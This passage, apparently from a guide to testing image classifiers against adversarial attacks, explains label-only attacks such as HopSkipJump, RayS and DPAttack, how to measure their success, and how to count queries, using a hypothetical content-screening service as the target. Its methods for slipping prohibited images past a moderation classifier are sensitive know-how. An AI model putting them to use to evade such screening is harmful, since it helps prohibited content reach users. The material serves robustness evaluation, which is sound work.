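At the first boundary point, raising a slightly gives a wrong answer and raising b slightly gives a right one. With these two patterns, g = ½[(1, 0) − (0, 1)] = (0.5, −0.5). The l-infinity version uses only the signs of g, so it raises a and lowers b by the same amount. Its binary search then tightens a limit on how far each pixel may be from the original until the label is about to flip. The final distance of 0.10 is the smallest possible for this image. The round takes about 19 queries if each binary search uses eight, while the score-based attack took five in all.

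On a photograph, the attack uses 100 patterns in the first round and 100√t in round t, so 1,000 queries cover about five rounds. About half of these test images get the correct label. At the screening service that label is "flagged", which may be worse for the attacker than "permitted".

Chen, Jordan and Wainwright compared the attack with Boundary Attack against a ResNet-50, using 100 ImageNet photographs. The table gives their median l-infinity distances, converted to steps on the 255-step brightness scale.

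| Attack | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack, untargeted | 66.8 | 59.7 | 7.7 |
| HopSkipJump, untargeted | 14.5 | 4.3 | 1.8 |
| HopSkipJump, targeted | 83.9 | 55.8 | 23.2 |

With the screening claim's limit of 4 steps, HopSkipJump would have failed on more than half of these photographs after 5,000 queries and succeeded on more than half after 20,000. A tester who ran only this attack, for 1,000 queries, could easily conclude that an undefended model was robust.

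The attack's default δ also causes a problem for uploaded files. It is the current distance divided by the number of values in the image. At an l2 distance of 10, that is 10/150,528, or about 0.00007, while one brightness step is about 0.004. If the tester saves the test images as 8-bit files, rounding erases the patterns. Every test image becomes the same file and gets the same answer, so the estimate is zero. The tester has to increase δ until the patterns survive rounding.

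### Searching over signs with RayS and SignFlip

Chen and Gu designed RayS for l-infinity limits, where the attacker mainly has to choose which values to raise and which to lower. A direction is a list of plus and minus signs, one for each value, and moving a distance r along it changes every value by r. RayS searches for the direction that reaches the boundary at the smallest r.

RayS starts with a direction of all plus signs, finds the boundary by binary search, and then flips the signs of one block of values at a time. After each flip, it uses a single query to test the new direction at the shortest distance found so far. If the classifier gets the label wrong, a binary search finds the new, shorter distance. Otherwise, the query hasn't shown that the new direction is better, and RayS drops it. The blocks start large and shrink, because neighbouring values often need the same sign.

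In the two-pixel example, raising both values reaches the boundary at r = 0.30. If the sign for a is flipped, the classifier is still right at that distance, so RayS rejects that flip after one query. Flipping the sign for b makes the classifier wrong, and binary search then reduces r to 0.10. RayS doesn't estimate a gradient and has no step size to tune. A tester who implements it from the paper should check the binary search, because its two branches are swapped in the printed pseudocode.

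RayS can also reveal gradient masking. On several defences claimed to be highly robust, Chen and Gu found that accuracy under RayS was up to 28 percentage points lower than under PGD.

SignFlip also searches over signs, but it keeps a change that already works and modifies it at random. In each round, it shrinks the change and then flips the signs of a few of its entries. Chen, Zhang and colleagues found in *Boosting Decision-based Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Random Sign Flip* that these flips considerably strengthen label-only l-infinity attacks. SignFlip mostly beat score-based methods when a system returned only its top score. *RobustBlack* (2024) notes that it depends on a good starting image and may do less well under l2 limits.

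A later attack, *ADBA* (2024), saves queries by comparing two directions without using binary search to locate the boundary precisely along each. It tests both directions at the same distance, and if only one gives a wrong answer, that one is better.

### DPAttack

*Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents DPAttack, which improves the starting direction and the search over signs.

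To choose a starting direction, the attacker divides the photograph into small blocks and converts each into frequency components, which separate broad shading from fine detail. The attacker measures how much each component varies from block to block, draws random noise with the same variation, converts it back into pixels, and keeps only the sign of each pixel value. This requires no queries. On ResNet-50, the median distance to the boundary in this direction was 0.069 in l-infinity, compared with 0.341 for Gaussian noise and 0.533 for the RayS starting direction.

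Liu and colleagues explain this by arguing that models are most sensitive to the components that vary most in natural images. Their evidence for this explanation is uneven, so the shorter distances support the method better than the explanation does. On ResNet-50, the correlation between variation and sensitivity was above 0.9 for both colour channels but only 0.03 for brightness. On one transformer, the correlation for brightness was 0.81.

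The search then treats each run of neighbouring values with the same sign as one unit. For a 224 by 224 photograph, this reduces about 150,000 signs to between 6,000 and 20,000 units, depending on the block size. The search flips large groups of units first and smaller groups later, comparing pairs of directions much as ADBA does.

The experiments covered more than 15 models, including ordinary and adversarially trained classifiers. The data sets included CIFAR-10, ImageNet and ObjectNet, which contains photographs of objects in unusual settings. The table shows untargeted success rates on ResNet-50 with ImageNet photographs and an l-infinity limit of 0.05. The two versions of DPAttack differ in whether the block size is the same for every image or chosen for each one.

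| Query budget | HopSkipJump | RayS | ADBA | DPAttack, fixed size | DPAttack, size per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0% | 2.0% | 0% | 20.5% | 0% |
| 20 | 6.5% | 2.0% | 3.5% | 37.0% | 39.5% |
| 50 | 6.0% | 16.5% | 22.5% | 51.5% | 55.0% |
| 100 | 15.0% | 25.0% | 49.5% | 62.0% | 66.0% |
| 1,000 | 20.5% | 89.5% | 93.5% | 95.5% | 97.5% |
| 5,000 | 21.0% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Choosing a block size takes about 15 queries on ordinary models and 25 on adversarially trained ones, so the version that chooses a size for each image is weak at budgets below about 20 queries and useless at 5. Liu and colleagues suggest tuning the size on a few images and reusing it, but this can't be done on the target model if the claim being tested allows no preparation queries. The fixed-size version avoids these queries, but its results benefit from hindsight because it uses the size that had the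 best average success over all budgets.

HopSkipJump does much worse in this table than in its own paper, where its median distance on a ResNet-50 after 5,000 queries was 0.017. It therefore met the 0.05 limit on at least half of the photographs in that paper, compared with 21% in this table. Different photographs are unlikely to explain such a large gap, but different settings might. ADBA is a safer baseline for judging DPAttack, whose lead over it is large at 50 queries but small at 1,000. The table also omits CISA, which Zheng and colleagues ranked first among label-only attacks.

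DPAttack also worked on four commercial image-labelling services. With the same limit, the per-image version succeeded on 100% of images at Imagga and Google, 90% at Baidu and 75% at Tencent, with medians of 21 to 23 queries. ADBA's success rates ranged from 33% to 83%. Both attacks are untargeted, and a service with thousands of labels may have several suitable names for one object. If a change from "dog" to "puppy" counts as a success, the rates overstate the practical harm.

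### How much protection comes from hiding scores

Hiding the scores now gives little protection against an untargeted attack on an ordinary classifier. With labels alone, RayS needed an average of 522 queries and a median of 263 on ResNet-50 at a limit of 0.05, and the per-image version of DPAttack needed 180 and 39. Square Attack, which uses the scores, needed 73 and 11 at the same limit. The comparison is rough because the experiments didn't use the same images, but it suggests that an attacker without scores needs only about two to four times as many queries with DPAttack as an attacker with scores needs with Square Attack.

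Targeted attacks still need many more queries. DPAttack's results are all untargeted, and HopSkipJump took 10,000 to 20,000 queries to produce good targeted examples on ImageNet. Training a model to resist small changes (adversarial training) also protects it more than hiding its scores does. With 1,000 queries, DPAttack succeeded on about half of the ImageNet photographs against an adversarially trained model, and on just over a fifth of the CIFAR-10 images against another.

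An untargeted attack is enough against the screening service, but the ResNet-50 figures don't predict how often it would succeed there. The ResNet-50 tests used a limit of 0.05, which is almost 13 brightness steps, about three times the service's limit of 4. ImageNet also has 1,000 classes, including many similar dog breeds, so the nearest wrong label may be closer than in a model with two classes.

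### Choosing the start, the norm and the goal

For an untargeted attack, the tester can start from noise, from a photograph of another class, or from the original image with increasing noise blended in until the label changes. A targeted attack must start from an image that the model already assigns to the target class. One passage in the HopSkipJump paper swaps the starting images for the two attacks, but its description of the experiments is correct.

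The tester can compare several starts with few queries. After a binary search on the first, the tester checks each later candidate with one query at the best distance so far, and searches again only if the system misclassifies that image. But the closest start isn't always the best, because a start also has to suit the search method. Liu and colleagues ran ADBA's search on a transformer with 500 queries per image. It succeeded on 75.5% of images from their own start, 76.5% from a random photograph and 52.5% from Gaussian noise. When they combined their start with their own search, the success rate was 85.5%.

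The attack should minimise distance in the norm that the claim uses. Suppose one altered photograph has 100 values changed by 20 steps each, and another has all 150,528 values changed by 4 steps each. Their l2 distances are about 0.8 and 6.1, so the first is the better result for an l2 attack, even though it far exceeds an l-infinity limit of 4 steps and the second meets that limit. Boundary Attack minimises l2 distance, RayS and SignFlip suit l-infinity, and HopSkipJump has a version for each.

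Repeated starts help because a search that makes only small improvements can get stuck. Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2019) note in *BOSH* that label-only attacks of this kind often stop at a local minimum, an image that no small change improves even though a better one exists elsewhere. When Brendel and colleagues ran Boundary Attack ten times on one image, it ended at two different solutions, about equally far from the original. The risk of getting stuck is greater in a targeted attack that starts from an arbitrary photograph of the target class. All starts share the same query budget, so two starts at the screening service get an average of 500 queries each.

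### Reading the distance-against-queries curve

After every query, the tester should record the smallest distance reached so far for that photograph. This distance never rises, and it usually drops steeply during the first binary search and then more slowly.

| Queries | First start: best distance | Second start: best distance |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 40 | 55 |
| 100 | 18 | 30 |
| 200 | 9.2 | 14 |
| 300 | 9.0 | 8.0 |
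| 400 | 9.0 | 5.5 |
| 500 | 9.0 | 4.4 |

Both runs fail, but for different reasons. The first curve levels off far above the limit, and the second goes lower on the same photograph, so the first run must have had a bad starting point. The second curve is still falling when the run ends, which suggests that the run stopped too early. Giving the second run the last 200 queries from the first would probably have produced a success.

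The distance can level off before the attack has finished. In the earlier ImageNet results, Boundary Attack's median distance fell only from 66.8 to 59.7 steps between 1,000 and 5,000 queries, then dropped to 7.7 by 20,000. HopSkipJump was still improving at 25,000. If the curve flattens and the budget allows, the tester should try a new starting point or a different attack before concluding that the photograph is far from the boundary.

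With a fixed limit, the tester can stop as soon as the exact file submitted is within the limit and is misclassified. Otherwise, the run should continue until the budget is spent. A separate curve for each photograph is more useful here than a median curve, which can keep falling while some runs are stuck.

### Running HopSkipJump with HEART

HEART, a Python library for testing image classifiers, includes a worked example of HopSkipJump in *How to Simulate Black Box Attacks*. The tester loads ten drone photographs and a six-class model, wraps the model in a standard interface, runs the attack, and compares the labels and l2 distances before and after.

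The untargeted example allows only one attempt to find a misclassified starting image, while the targeted example allows 100. The untargeted example's log contains eight messages that no start was found and that the software is returning the original image. Those eight attacks never began, but a tester who looked only at the final labels could count them as evidence of robustness. A curve for any of them would have no points.

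The guide also suggests that a targeted attack can sometimes be easier because its goal is better defined, but Chen, Jordan and Wainwright found targeted attacks harder with HopSkipJump on every data set and model they tested. To adapt the procedure to the screening claim, a tester would switch to the l-infinity norm, allow more attempts to find a starting point, and count queries separately, since the example limits rounds, not total queries.

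## Measuring whether the attack succeeded

When the attacks have finished, the tester has three records for each image: the label the target model gave the original, the label it gave the final altered file, and the size of the change. The tester summarizes these records as a few fractions. These have different denominators, and published work often uses the same name for more than one of the fractions.

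### Five measures

Let N be the number of test images, C the number that the target model classifies correctly before the attack, and S the number of those C images on which the attack succeeds. The attack succeeds on an image if, within the query budget, it produces a file that the model mislabels and that differs from the original by no more than the perturbation limit.

| Measure | Formula | Question | True labels |
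|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | C / N | How often is the model right when nobody attacks it? | Needed |
| Accuracy under attack | (C − S) / N | How often is it still right when somebody does? | Needed |
| Attack success rate | S / C | How often can the attacker turn a right answer into a wrong one? | Needed to select the C images |
| Targeted success rate | T / C | How often can the attacker get a class chosen in advance? | Needed to select the C images, but not to recognise a success |
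| Median smallest perturbation | Median of d_1 to d_C | How large a change does the attack need on a typical image? | Needed to select the C images |

T is the number of images that, after the attack, the classifier assigns to the chosen class, which must differ from the true class. The distance d_i is the size of the smallest change the attack found that makes the classifier mislabel image i.

### A worked example

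Suppose a model classifies 800 of 1,000 images correctly, and an attack then changes the label on 600 of those 800.

- Clean accuracy is 800/1,000, or 80%.
- The attack success rate is 600/800, or 75%.
- Accuracy under attack is 200/1,000, or 20%.

Accuracy under attack equals clean accuracy times the share of attacks that fail, here 0.80 × 0.25 = 0.20, so a reader who has any two of these figures can check the third.

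If the tester counted the 200 initial errors as successes, the reported success rate would be 800/1,000, or 80%. That is the model's total error rate under attack, which a buyer may well want to know, but the attack caused only 600 of the 800 errors.

HEART's *Evaluation Metrics* distinguishes "robust" performance, measured on all images, from "adversarial" performance, measured only on images the model classified correctly before the attack. In its example, robust accuracy is 20% and adversarial accuracy is 25%. If two laboratories got this same result but one reported robust accuracy and the other adversarial accuracy, a reader could think their results differed.

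Another discrepancy can arise when software attacks all 1,000 images, including the 200 the model initially got wrong. If the attack tries to change the model's first answer on every image, it may correct some of those errors. If it corrects 30, the software would report 230 correct images and an accuracy of 23%. A real attacker would have left those 30 images alone, so the tester should still count them as errors and report 20%.

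The attack success rate can also make a poor classifier look better than it is. Suppose a second model classifies only 300 of the 1,000 images correctly, and the attack makes it misclassify 120 of those. Its attack success rate is 40%, compared with 75% for the first model, but its accuracy under attack is 18%, which is lower than the first model's 20%. A comparison between models therefore needs to report clean accuracy alongside the success rate.

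Suppose the tester assigns each of the 800 images a random target class, and a targeted attack gets the assigned class on 320 images and some other wrong class on 120. The targeted success rate is 320/800, or 40%, while counting every wrong label would give 55%. *STROKE* (Gupta, Pandya and colleagues, 2026), which introduces a score-based attack, draws each image's target once, with every other class equally likely, and keeps it fixed throughout the attack. If an attack could switch to whichever class was easiest, the result would no longer describe an attacker with a preset goal.

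### Smallest perturbations and the choice of limit

A label-only attack that gradually shrinks its change to an image gives a distance for each image. Suppose six of seven images need changes of 2, 3, 3, 5, 8 and 12 brightness steps, and the attack never finds a wrong label for the seventh. The tester should treat the failure as an infinite distance, which makes the median 5. Leaving it out would lower the median to 4 and make the model look weaker. Including images that the model got wrong from the start would also lower the median, because their distance is zero.

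If an attack fails on more than half of the images, it has no finite median distance. *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* (2019) plots median distances for several attacks and omits the line for any attack that succeeded on less than half of the images.

The median also doesn't show how often the attack succeeds within a particular limit. With a limit of 4 steps, the attack succeeds on three of the seven images, or 43%, but another set with the same median could have no successes at that limit. *Back in Black* (Mahmood and Rathbun, 2021), a survey of 20 attacks, similarly criticizes papers that report only a median distance, because readers cannot tell what share of the images the model got wrong.

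A success rate at one limit can be misleading because an attack may do well at that limit and poorly at another, as *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) points out. The paper describes curves of accuracy against the limit as a common remedy. A smaller area under the curve means that the attack reduces accuracy at smaller limits. An attack that searches for the smallest change gives the whole curve in one run, because the tester can count how many of the changes it found fall below each limit. An attack that works inside a fixed limit, such as Square Attack, needs a separate run for each point.

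The tester should choose the main perturbation limit before seeing the results. *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* instead chose l-infinity limits for each model and scenario so that the best attack left accuracy at roughly 50%. This is useful for comparing attacks, because they all look alike at a limit where every attack succeeds or every attack fails. But the models then face different limits, so their accuracies can't be used to rank them.

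Mahmood and Rathbun propose three yes-or-no questions for checking whether two published success rates are comparable: whether a success required a wrong label, whether it had to come within a fixed number of queries, and whether the change had to stay within a fixed limit. They compare a 100% success rate for ZO-ADMM with 92.2% for Square Attack on the same type of network. The higher rate doesn't show that ZO-ADMM is stronger, because Square Attack had to stay within an l2 limit and ZO-ADMM had no perturbation limit. (The survey's table gives ZO-ADMM 98%, which does not affect the argument.) By their classification, only two of the 20 attacks reported success under all three conditions.

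### How much could be chance

The 800 images are a sample, and another 800 would give a slightly different success rate. If the tester drew them at random, a standard approximation for the 95% confidence interval is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the measured rate and n the number of images attacked. For 600 successes in 800, this is 0.75 ± 0.03, or 72% to 78%. Over many repeated samples, about 95% of intervals calculated in this way would contain the true rate for that attack.

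The approximation works badly for small samples and for rates close to 0% or 100%. With no successes, for instance, it gives an interval of zero width. The Wilson interval is a better default:

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

For 600 in 800 it gives 71.9% to 77.9%, almost the same answer. Against the screening service, an attacker who split 1,000 queries between two attacks succeeded on 52 of 500 photographs. That is a rate of 10.4%, with an interval from 8.0% to 13.4% that includes the claimed threshold of 10%.

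Halving the width of the confidence interval takes about four times as many images. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind* (2026), a study of attacks on language models that accept images, used 100 images per model, and a success rate of 64% had an interval from 54.2% to 72.7%. On another model, the two best attacks reached 85% and 84%, and the paper advises caution about a difference that small.

When an attack never succeeds, the tester can calculate the highest true success rate that would not make this result surprising. If the true rate is p, the chance of no success in 300 trials is (1 − p)^300. Setting this to 5% gives p = 0.00994, so the 95% upper bound is about 1%. Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives nearly the same answer. After no successes on ten images, the upper bound is about 26%.

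Verifying a very low failure rate therefore requires a very large test. To support a claim that an attack succeeds on at most one image in a million, a tester would need to try about three million images and see no successes. Meyers (2025) likewise argues in the doctoral thesis *Trustworthy Machine Learning* that using ordinary accuracy tests to verify even the weakest safety-critical requirements would take millions of samples.

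The 1% bound applies only to the attack the tester ran, with its settings and budget. A different attack could succeed on most of the same 300 images, and no confidence interval accounts for that. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) offers a partial check. The tester builds a two-class version of the model with adversarial examples planted inside the perturbation limit and runs the attack to see whether it finds them. If the attack can't find nearly all of them at any difficulty setting of the test, its failures on the real model are weak evidence of robustness.

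The tester also compares the attack with random changes. If the attack finds 95% of the planted examples and random changes find 90%, the test was too easy to show that the attack works better than chance. If random changes find only 5%, the attack has passed. An attack needs to pass this test, but passing isn't enough, because the real model's adversarial examples may be harder to find than the planted ones. A laboratory that holds the model can build such a test, but an outsider with only query access generally can't.

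### Comparing two attacks on the same images

Comparing the separate confidence intervals of two attacks wastes information when both were run on the same images. McNemar's test uses only the images on which exactly one attack succeeds, because those on which both succeed or both fail don't help determine which is stronger.

In the screening example, attack A succeeded on 38 photographs, attack B on 31, and both on 14. So only A succeeded on 24 photographs, and only B on 17. If the attacks were equally strong, each of these 41 photographs would be equally likely to fall in either group, and a split at least as uneven as 24 to 17 would happen about 35% of the time. The results are therefore weak evidence that A is better.

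*ARMOR++* (2026), a study of attacks on deepfake detectors, uses this test for its main comparisons. Where it lacks the result for each image, it reports whether the intervals overlap but does not treat the difference as formally tested. A laboratory should keep the individual results, because the test requires them and nobody can recover them from two percentages.

### Choosing images and repeating runs

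The confidence interval applies to the population of images from which the tester drew the sample. If the claim is about photographs that users upload, a random sample of past uploads supports it much better than a standard benchmark does. The tester should finalize the sample before starting the attack and record any image on which the attack software crashed or found no starting point, because dropping these images afterwards would raise the success rate.

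A sample that contains near-duplicate images provides less information than its size suggests. An attack will often succeed on all of ten consecutive frames from one video or fail on all of them, so 800 frames from 80 videos may provide little more information than 80 separate photographs.

When comparing two models, the tester must also choose which images to attack, because each model classifies a different set correctly. The tester can limit the attack to images that both models classify correctly, which gives them the same task but leaves out images that at least one misclassifies even without an attack. Reporting accuracy under attack on the full sample keeps those images in the comparison.

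The mix of classes in the test set also affects the success rate. Suppose the test set for the screening service contains 400 correctly flagged photographs of weapons and 100 of violence. The attack succeeds on 20 of the weapons photographs (5%) and 30 of the violent ones (30%), so the overall rate is 50/500, or 10%. If real uploads contain equal numbers of each, the expected rate is (5% + 30%)/2, or 17.5%. An attacker who has many violent photographs and wants to publish only one may care more about the 30%. The tester should report each class separately with its own 95% confidence interval, which is 22% to 40% for 30 successes in 100.

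Many attacks also make random choices, which the software generates from a starting number called a seed, so the same attack on the same image can succeed with one seed and fail with another. Suppose the tester runs the attack with three seeds on each of the 800 images and gets the following results.

| Seeds that succeed | Images |
|---|---|
| All three | 500 |
| Two | 60 |
| One | 90 |
| None | 150 |

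The success rate averaged over all 2,400 runs is 71%. If an image counts as a success when at least two of its three seeds succeed, the rate is 560/800, or 70%. If one successful seed is enough, the rate is 650/800, or 81%. The 81% rate assumes an attacker who can make three complete runs on each image, so it fits the claim only if all three runs together stay within the query budget.

An image that is easy to attack with one seed is usually easy with the others, so the three runs do not make 2,400 independent trials. *ARMOR++* ran each method with three seeds, took the majority result for each image, and calculated the interval from the number of images. It reports the variation between seeds separately. Treating all the runs as independent would have made its intervals about 40% too narrow.

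### Combining several attacks

A real attacker needs only one attack to work. When a claim covers any attack within the budget, an image counts as safe only if every attack fails on it:

accuracy under attack = (1/N) × Σ_i min_a r_ia

Here r_ia is 1 if the model still classifies image i correctly after attack a, and 0 otherwise. The tester takes the minimum over attacks for each image, then averages these minimums over all images. Images that the model misclassified before any attack count as 0.

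Suppose three attacks succeed on 600, 480 and 320 of the 800 correctly classified images, and at least one of them succeeds on 700.

| Way of combining | Images changed | Attack success rate | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the three attacks | 467 | 58% | 33% |
| Strongest attack alone | 600 | 75% | 20% |
| Any attack, image by image | 700 | 87.5% | 10% |

The average success rate describes an attacker who picks one of the three attacks at random and never tries another. Adding a weak attack to the evaluation can also make the model look safer than before. A fourth attack that never succeeded would lower the average from 58% to 44% without making the model any safer. Adding an attack can never lower the image-by-image rate, however.

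The strongest attack alone is a better summary than the average, but it still misses 100 images on which another attack succeeded. The best attacks to add are ones that search in different ways, because two nearly identical attacks tend to fail on the same images. Each added attack uses queries, so a tester with a fixed query budget has to divide it among the attacks, as in the screening example.

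This rule assumes that a success is repeatable. If the target model's output varies randomly, many attempts can produce a wrong label by luck, so the tester needs to submit the same file again before counting it as a success.

### Checking the submitted file

Attack software usually works with fractional pixel values, while image files normally store brightness as whole numbers from 0 to 255. Rounding to whole numbers can make a successful attack fail. Label-only attacks are particularly prone to this because they stop just across the decision boundary.

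Rounding can also break the perturbation limit. An l-infinity limit of 0.05 is 12.75 steps. A pixel value that starts at 100 and moves up by the full limit becomes 112.75, which rounds to 113, a change of 13 steps, or about 0.051. The tester can avoid this by rounding towards the original, in this case to 112, and then querying the model again. The problem does not arise if the limit and the original pixel values are both whole numbers of steps, as with a limit of 4/255 on an original in whole steps.

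Compression can change an image more than rounding does. A lossless format such as PNG preserves the rounded values. If the service accepts only JPEG files, the attack should compress every candidate before submitting it, so that the search is based on the image the service receives.

For each claimed success, the tester should carry out the following checks with a program separate from the attack software.

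1. Open the saved file and confirm that its dimensions match the original's.
2. Calculate the change from the original, in the norm and at the point in processing that the claim specifies.
3. Submit that same file to the complete target model and record the label.
4. Keep the file, the original, both labels and the version of the target model, so that someone else can repeat the check.

An evaluator has to check the size of the change in each image. STROKE, the attack by Gupta and colleagues, paints small coloured rectangles on a photograph, with area settings they call "nominal" 1% and 2%. Their algorithm adds rectangles until the average share of changed pixels across the batch reaches the setting, or until it reaches a maximum number of rectangles. It then moves and recolours the rectangles without checking the area again.

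An untargeted attack stops searching on an image once it succeeds, but that image's small changed area still counts in the average. If half the batch succeeds with 1% of pixels changed, the other half can reach 3% before the average reaches 2%, so the hardest images may get the largest changes. The published success rates are valid for these nominal settings, but to claim that no more than 2% of any photograph changes, the tester would have to exclude every success above 2%.

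### Whether people still see the original class

A file can pass all these checks and still show something different from the original. To check for this, the tester can ask several people to label the successful images without telling them the original class or the model's prediction. The tester should mix in unaltered images at random, because people also disagree about ordinary photographs. Reviewers should see the images at the size and for the length of time that a user would.

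If reviewers find that 30 of the 600 successful images no longer show the original class, the tester should count those 30 as failed attacks. The success rate then falls from 75% (600/800) to 71% (570/800). The tester could also continue the attack on those images with any remaining queries.

Reviewing a random sample of the successes takes less work than reviewing all of them. If 5 of 100 sampled images have changed class, the estimated share is 5%, with an interval of 2% to 11%. That is precise enough if the result is far from the threshold, but if it is close, every success should be reviewed.

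### Whether small norms measure what matters

A norm limit can exclude changes that people would hardly notice. Shifting a photograph one pixel to the right leaves it looking the same but changes some pixel values along a sharp edge between black and white by almost 255 steps. An l-infinity limit of 4 steps forbids the shift. It also forbids a small sticker or a scratch, although neither would stop a person from recognising the object.

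Resistance to small changes may not carry over to these other kinds. Gupta and colleagues attacked a ResNet-50 trained to resist l-infinity changes of 4/255. At the nominal 2% setting, their rectangles succeeded on 100% of images, compared with 98.4% for an ordinary ResNet-50, so the training gave no visible protection against this attack. Results can differ widely even among lp norms. *Auto-ART* (2026) reports an average "multi-norm worst-case gap" of 23.5 percentage points across ten models.

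An attack that succeeds on a digital image can also fail once that image is photographed. In a preliminary test, Gupta and colleagues photographed altered images with a phone held 20 cm away and not tilted. STROKE's success rate fell from 99% on the digital images to 46% on the photographs. IMPACT, a competing attack, fell from 85% to 52%, which put it ahead of STROKE on photographs. That reversal could be chance, because even with 100 images per attack, the confidence intervals around 46% and 52% would overlap heavily. STROKE's drop from 99% to 46% is much harder to attribute to chance. If a system takes its input from a camera, testing it on digital files could overstate what an attacker can do.

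Meyers argues more broadly that common robustness metrics are "poor indicators of real-world adversarial performance". The evidence is the thesis's large survey of attacks and defences, in which defences that helped against one attack or distance measure did not consistently help against others. This is a good reason to doubt that one robustness score predicts another. But the survey used benchmark images and compared the results with the failure rates that safety standards allow. It did not follow attacks on systems in use, so it cannot show how inaccurate the usual metrics are in practice.

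The main argument for fixed norms is that they make results comparable. Anyone with the original and altered images can calculate the l-infinity distance between them and get the same answer, whereas people may disagree about whether an image "looks natural". Without a common limit, no one could tell whether an attack with a 100% success rate used a better search than one with 92.2% or made larger changes. A success within a small limit is also a real error by the model, even if most attackers would choose an easier method.

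This argument justifies using a norm to compare attacks or to test a claim that itself contains a norm, but not treating a low success rate within 4/255 as evidence about stickers, crops or camera images. If those matter for the product, the security target needs a separate success condition for each. For the screening service, one condition could let users crop up to 10% of the photograph or cover up to 2% of its pixels, with reviewers confirming that the prohibited content is still recognisable. The tester would then report the success rate under this condition separately from the rate within 4/255.

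## Measuring what success cost the attacker

Two attacks may both succeed on 60% of images, even though one uses 50 queries per image and the other uses 50,000. The tester therefore has to report the resources each attack used as well as its success rate. Researchers usually count queries. Depending on the service, an attacker may also spend money, use computing time or have accounts suspended, and the tester will need those figures too to judge attack potential.

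### What counts as a query

The safest rule is to count every image the target model receives, whatever the tester's reason for sending it. The tester can then work out how many of those images count toward the cap in the claim. A log for one photograph at the screening service might look like this.

| Event | Images the service receives | Counted against the claim's 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Check the label of the unaltered photograph | 1 | 0 |
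| Submit ten altered versions as one batch | 10 | 10 |
| Run attack A, which fails | 400 | 400 |
| Run attack B, which succeeds | 250 | 250 |
| Try 5,000 versions on a surrogate model | 0 | 0 |
| Resubmit the successful file as a check | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 662 | 660 |

The claim limits the number of altered versions, so the first check doesn't count toward that limit, and the claim explicitly excludes the last check. A tester who reported only attack B's 250 queries would understate the number of queries needed, because an attacker who didn't know which attack would work would have used queries on both.

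The wording of the claim doesn't make clear how to count repeats. If the tester sends the same altered file three times, that is one version but three queries, and the tester should count three because the service answered three times. If the attack software stores an answer and reuses it without contacting the service, the reuse doesn't count as a query.

Query counts can also be ambiguous when an attack processes images in batches. Gupta and colleagues limit their attack, STROKE, to 10,000 "candidate-evaluation rounds", and each round submits up to one candidate for every image still under attack. With a batch of 500 images, one round therefore uses at most one query per image but up to 500 queries in total.

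The published algorithm scores each unaltered image before it starts counting queries. It then fixes the list of images for 25 rounds at a time, so an image that succeeds in the first round can stay in the batch for the other 24. The target model answers those later queries too, but the recorded count stops at the first success. A few uncounted queries make little difference to an average in the hundreds but a large one in a test limited to 5 or 20.

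A query is a call to the target model, so calls to a surrogate don't count. Suya and colleagues used four surrogates to reduce Square Attack's average to 117 queries, a figure that excludes all the computation on the surrogates. The tester should report that computation separately, as computing time.

### Plotting success against budget

A single success rate describes a single budget. A curve covers every budget up to the limit:

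S(b) = (images on which the attack succeeded within b queries) / (images attacked)

In a hypothetical test, attacks A and B target the same five images, with a limit of 10,000 queries per image. Attack A succeeds after 100, 200 and 300 queries and fails on two images. Attack B succeeds after 100, 200, 300 and 4,000 queries and fails on one.

| Budget per image | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
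| 100 | 20% | 20% |
| 200 | 40% | 40% |
| 300 | 60% | 60% |
| 1,000 | 60% | 60% |
| 4,000 | 60% | 80% |
| 10,000 | 60% | 80% |

A buyer can see that the attacks are equally dangerous to a service that cuts users off after 1,000 queries, but that B is more dangerous to a service with no such cap.

A curve of success rate against query limit can never fall if it comes from one set of runs, because an image the attack beats within 3,000 queries still counts as a success at 5,000. In the ResNet-50 results that Liu and colleagues published for DPAttack and its competitors, HopSkipJump succeeded on 23.0% of images with a limit of 3,000 queries and on 21.0% with a limit of 5,000. The two figures must therefore come from separate runs. Chance could easily explain the difference, which is only four images out of 200.

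An attack needs a separate run for each query limit if its schedule depends on that limit, as Square Attack's schedule for shrinking its squares does. Otherwise, one long run gives the whole curve of success rate against number of queries.

### How an average can favour the worse attack

Many papers reduce the curve to an average number of queries. That average depends heavily on how they count the failures, as the same two attacks show.

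| Measure | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Images beaten | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Mean queries, successes only | 200 | 1,150 |
| Mean queries, failures charged 10,000 | 4,120 | 2,920 |
| All queries divided by successes | 6,867 | 3,650 |

Attack B succeeds on every image that A does, with the same number of queries, and on one more. Yet its success-only mean is almost six times as high, because the extra success took many queries. Attack A failed on that image, so its mean excludes it. The success-only medians, 200 for A and 250 for B, also misleadingly make B look worse.

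Counting each failure as the full limit puts B ahead, as it should be. This average equals the area between the curve and 100%, from zero up to the limit. Its weakness is that it depends on a limit the tester chose. If both attacks ran to 20,000 queries without another success, the averages would rise to 8,120 and 4,920, although neither attack would have needed more queries for the images it succeeded on.

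The last row is closest to the number of queries an attacker uses per success, because it includes the queries used on failures. It also shows when giving up early makes sense. With a limit of 500 queries per photograph, both attacks would use 1,600 queries for three successes, or 533 per success. An attacker with many interchangeable photographs would stop at that limit, while one who needs a particular photograph published would keep going.

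Two papers from 2026 calculate "average queries" differently. Liu and colleagues average over successful attacks only. Gupta and colleagues also include failed attacks, counting each as having used the full query limit, and put success-only figures in their supplement.

Liu and colleagues report results for two label-only attacks on ResNet-50 with a limit of 5,000 queries per image. One version of Bounce succeeds on 19.0% of images and averages 140 queries, while the per-image version of DPAttack, their own attack, succeeds on all of them and averages 180. Bounce's average is lower because it leaves out the failures. If each failure is counted as 5,000 queries, Bounce's average rises to about 4,077 and DPAttack's stays at 180. In discussing another version of Bounce, Liu and colleagues explain that DPAttack also succeeds on hard images, which need more queries, whereas Bounce fails on them.

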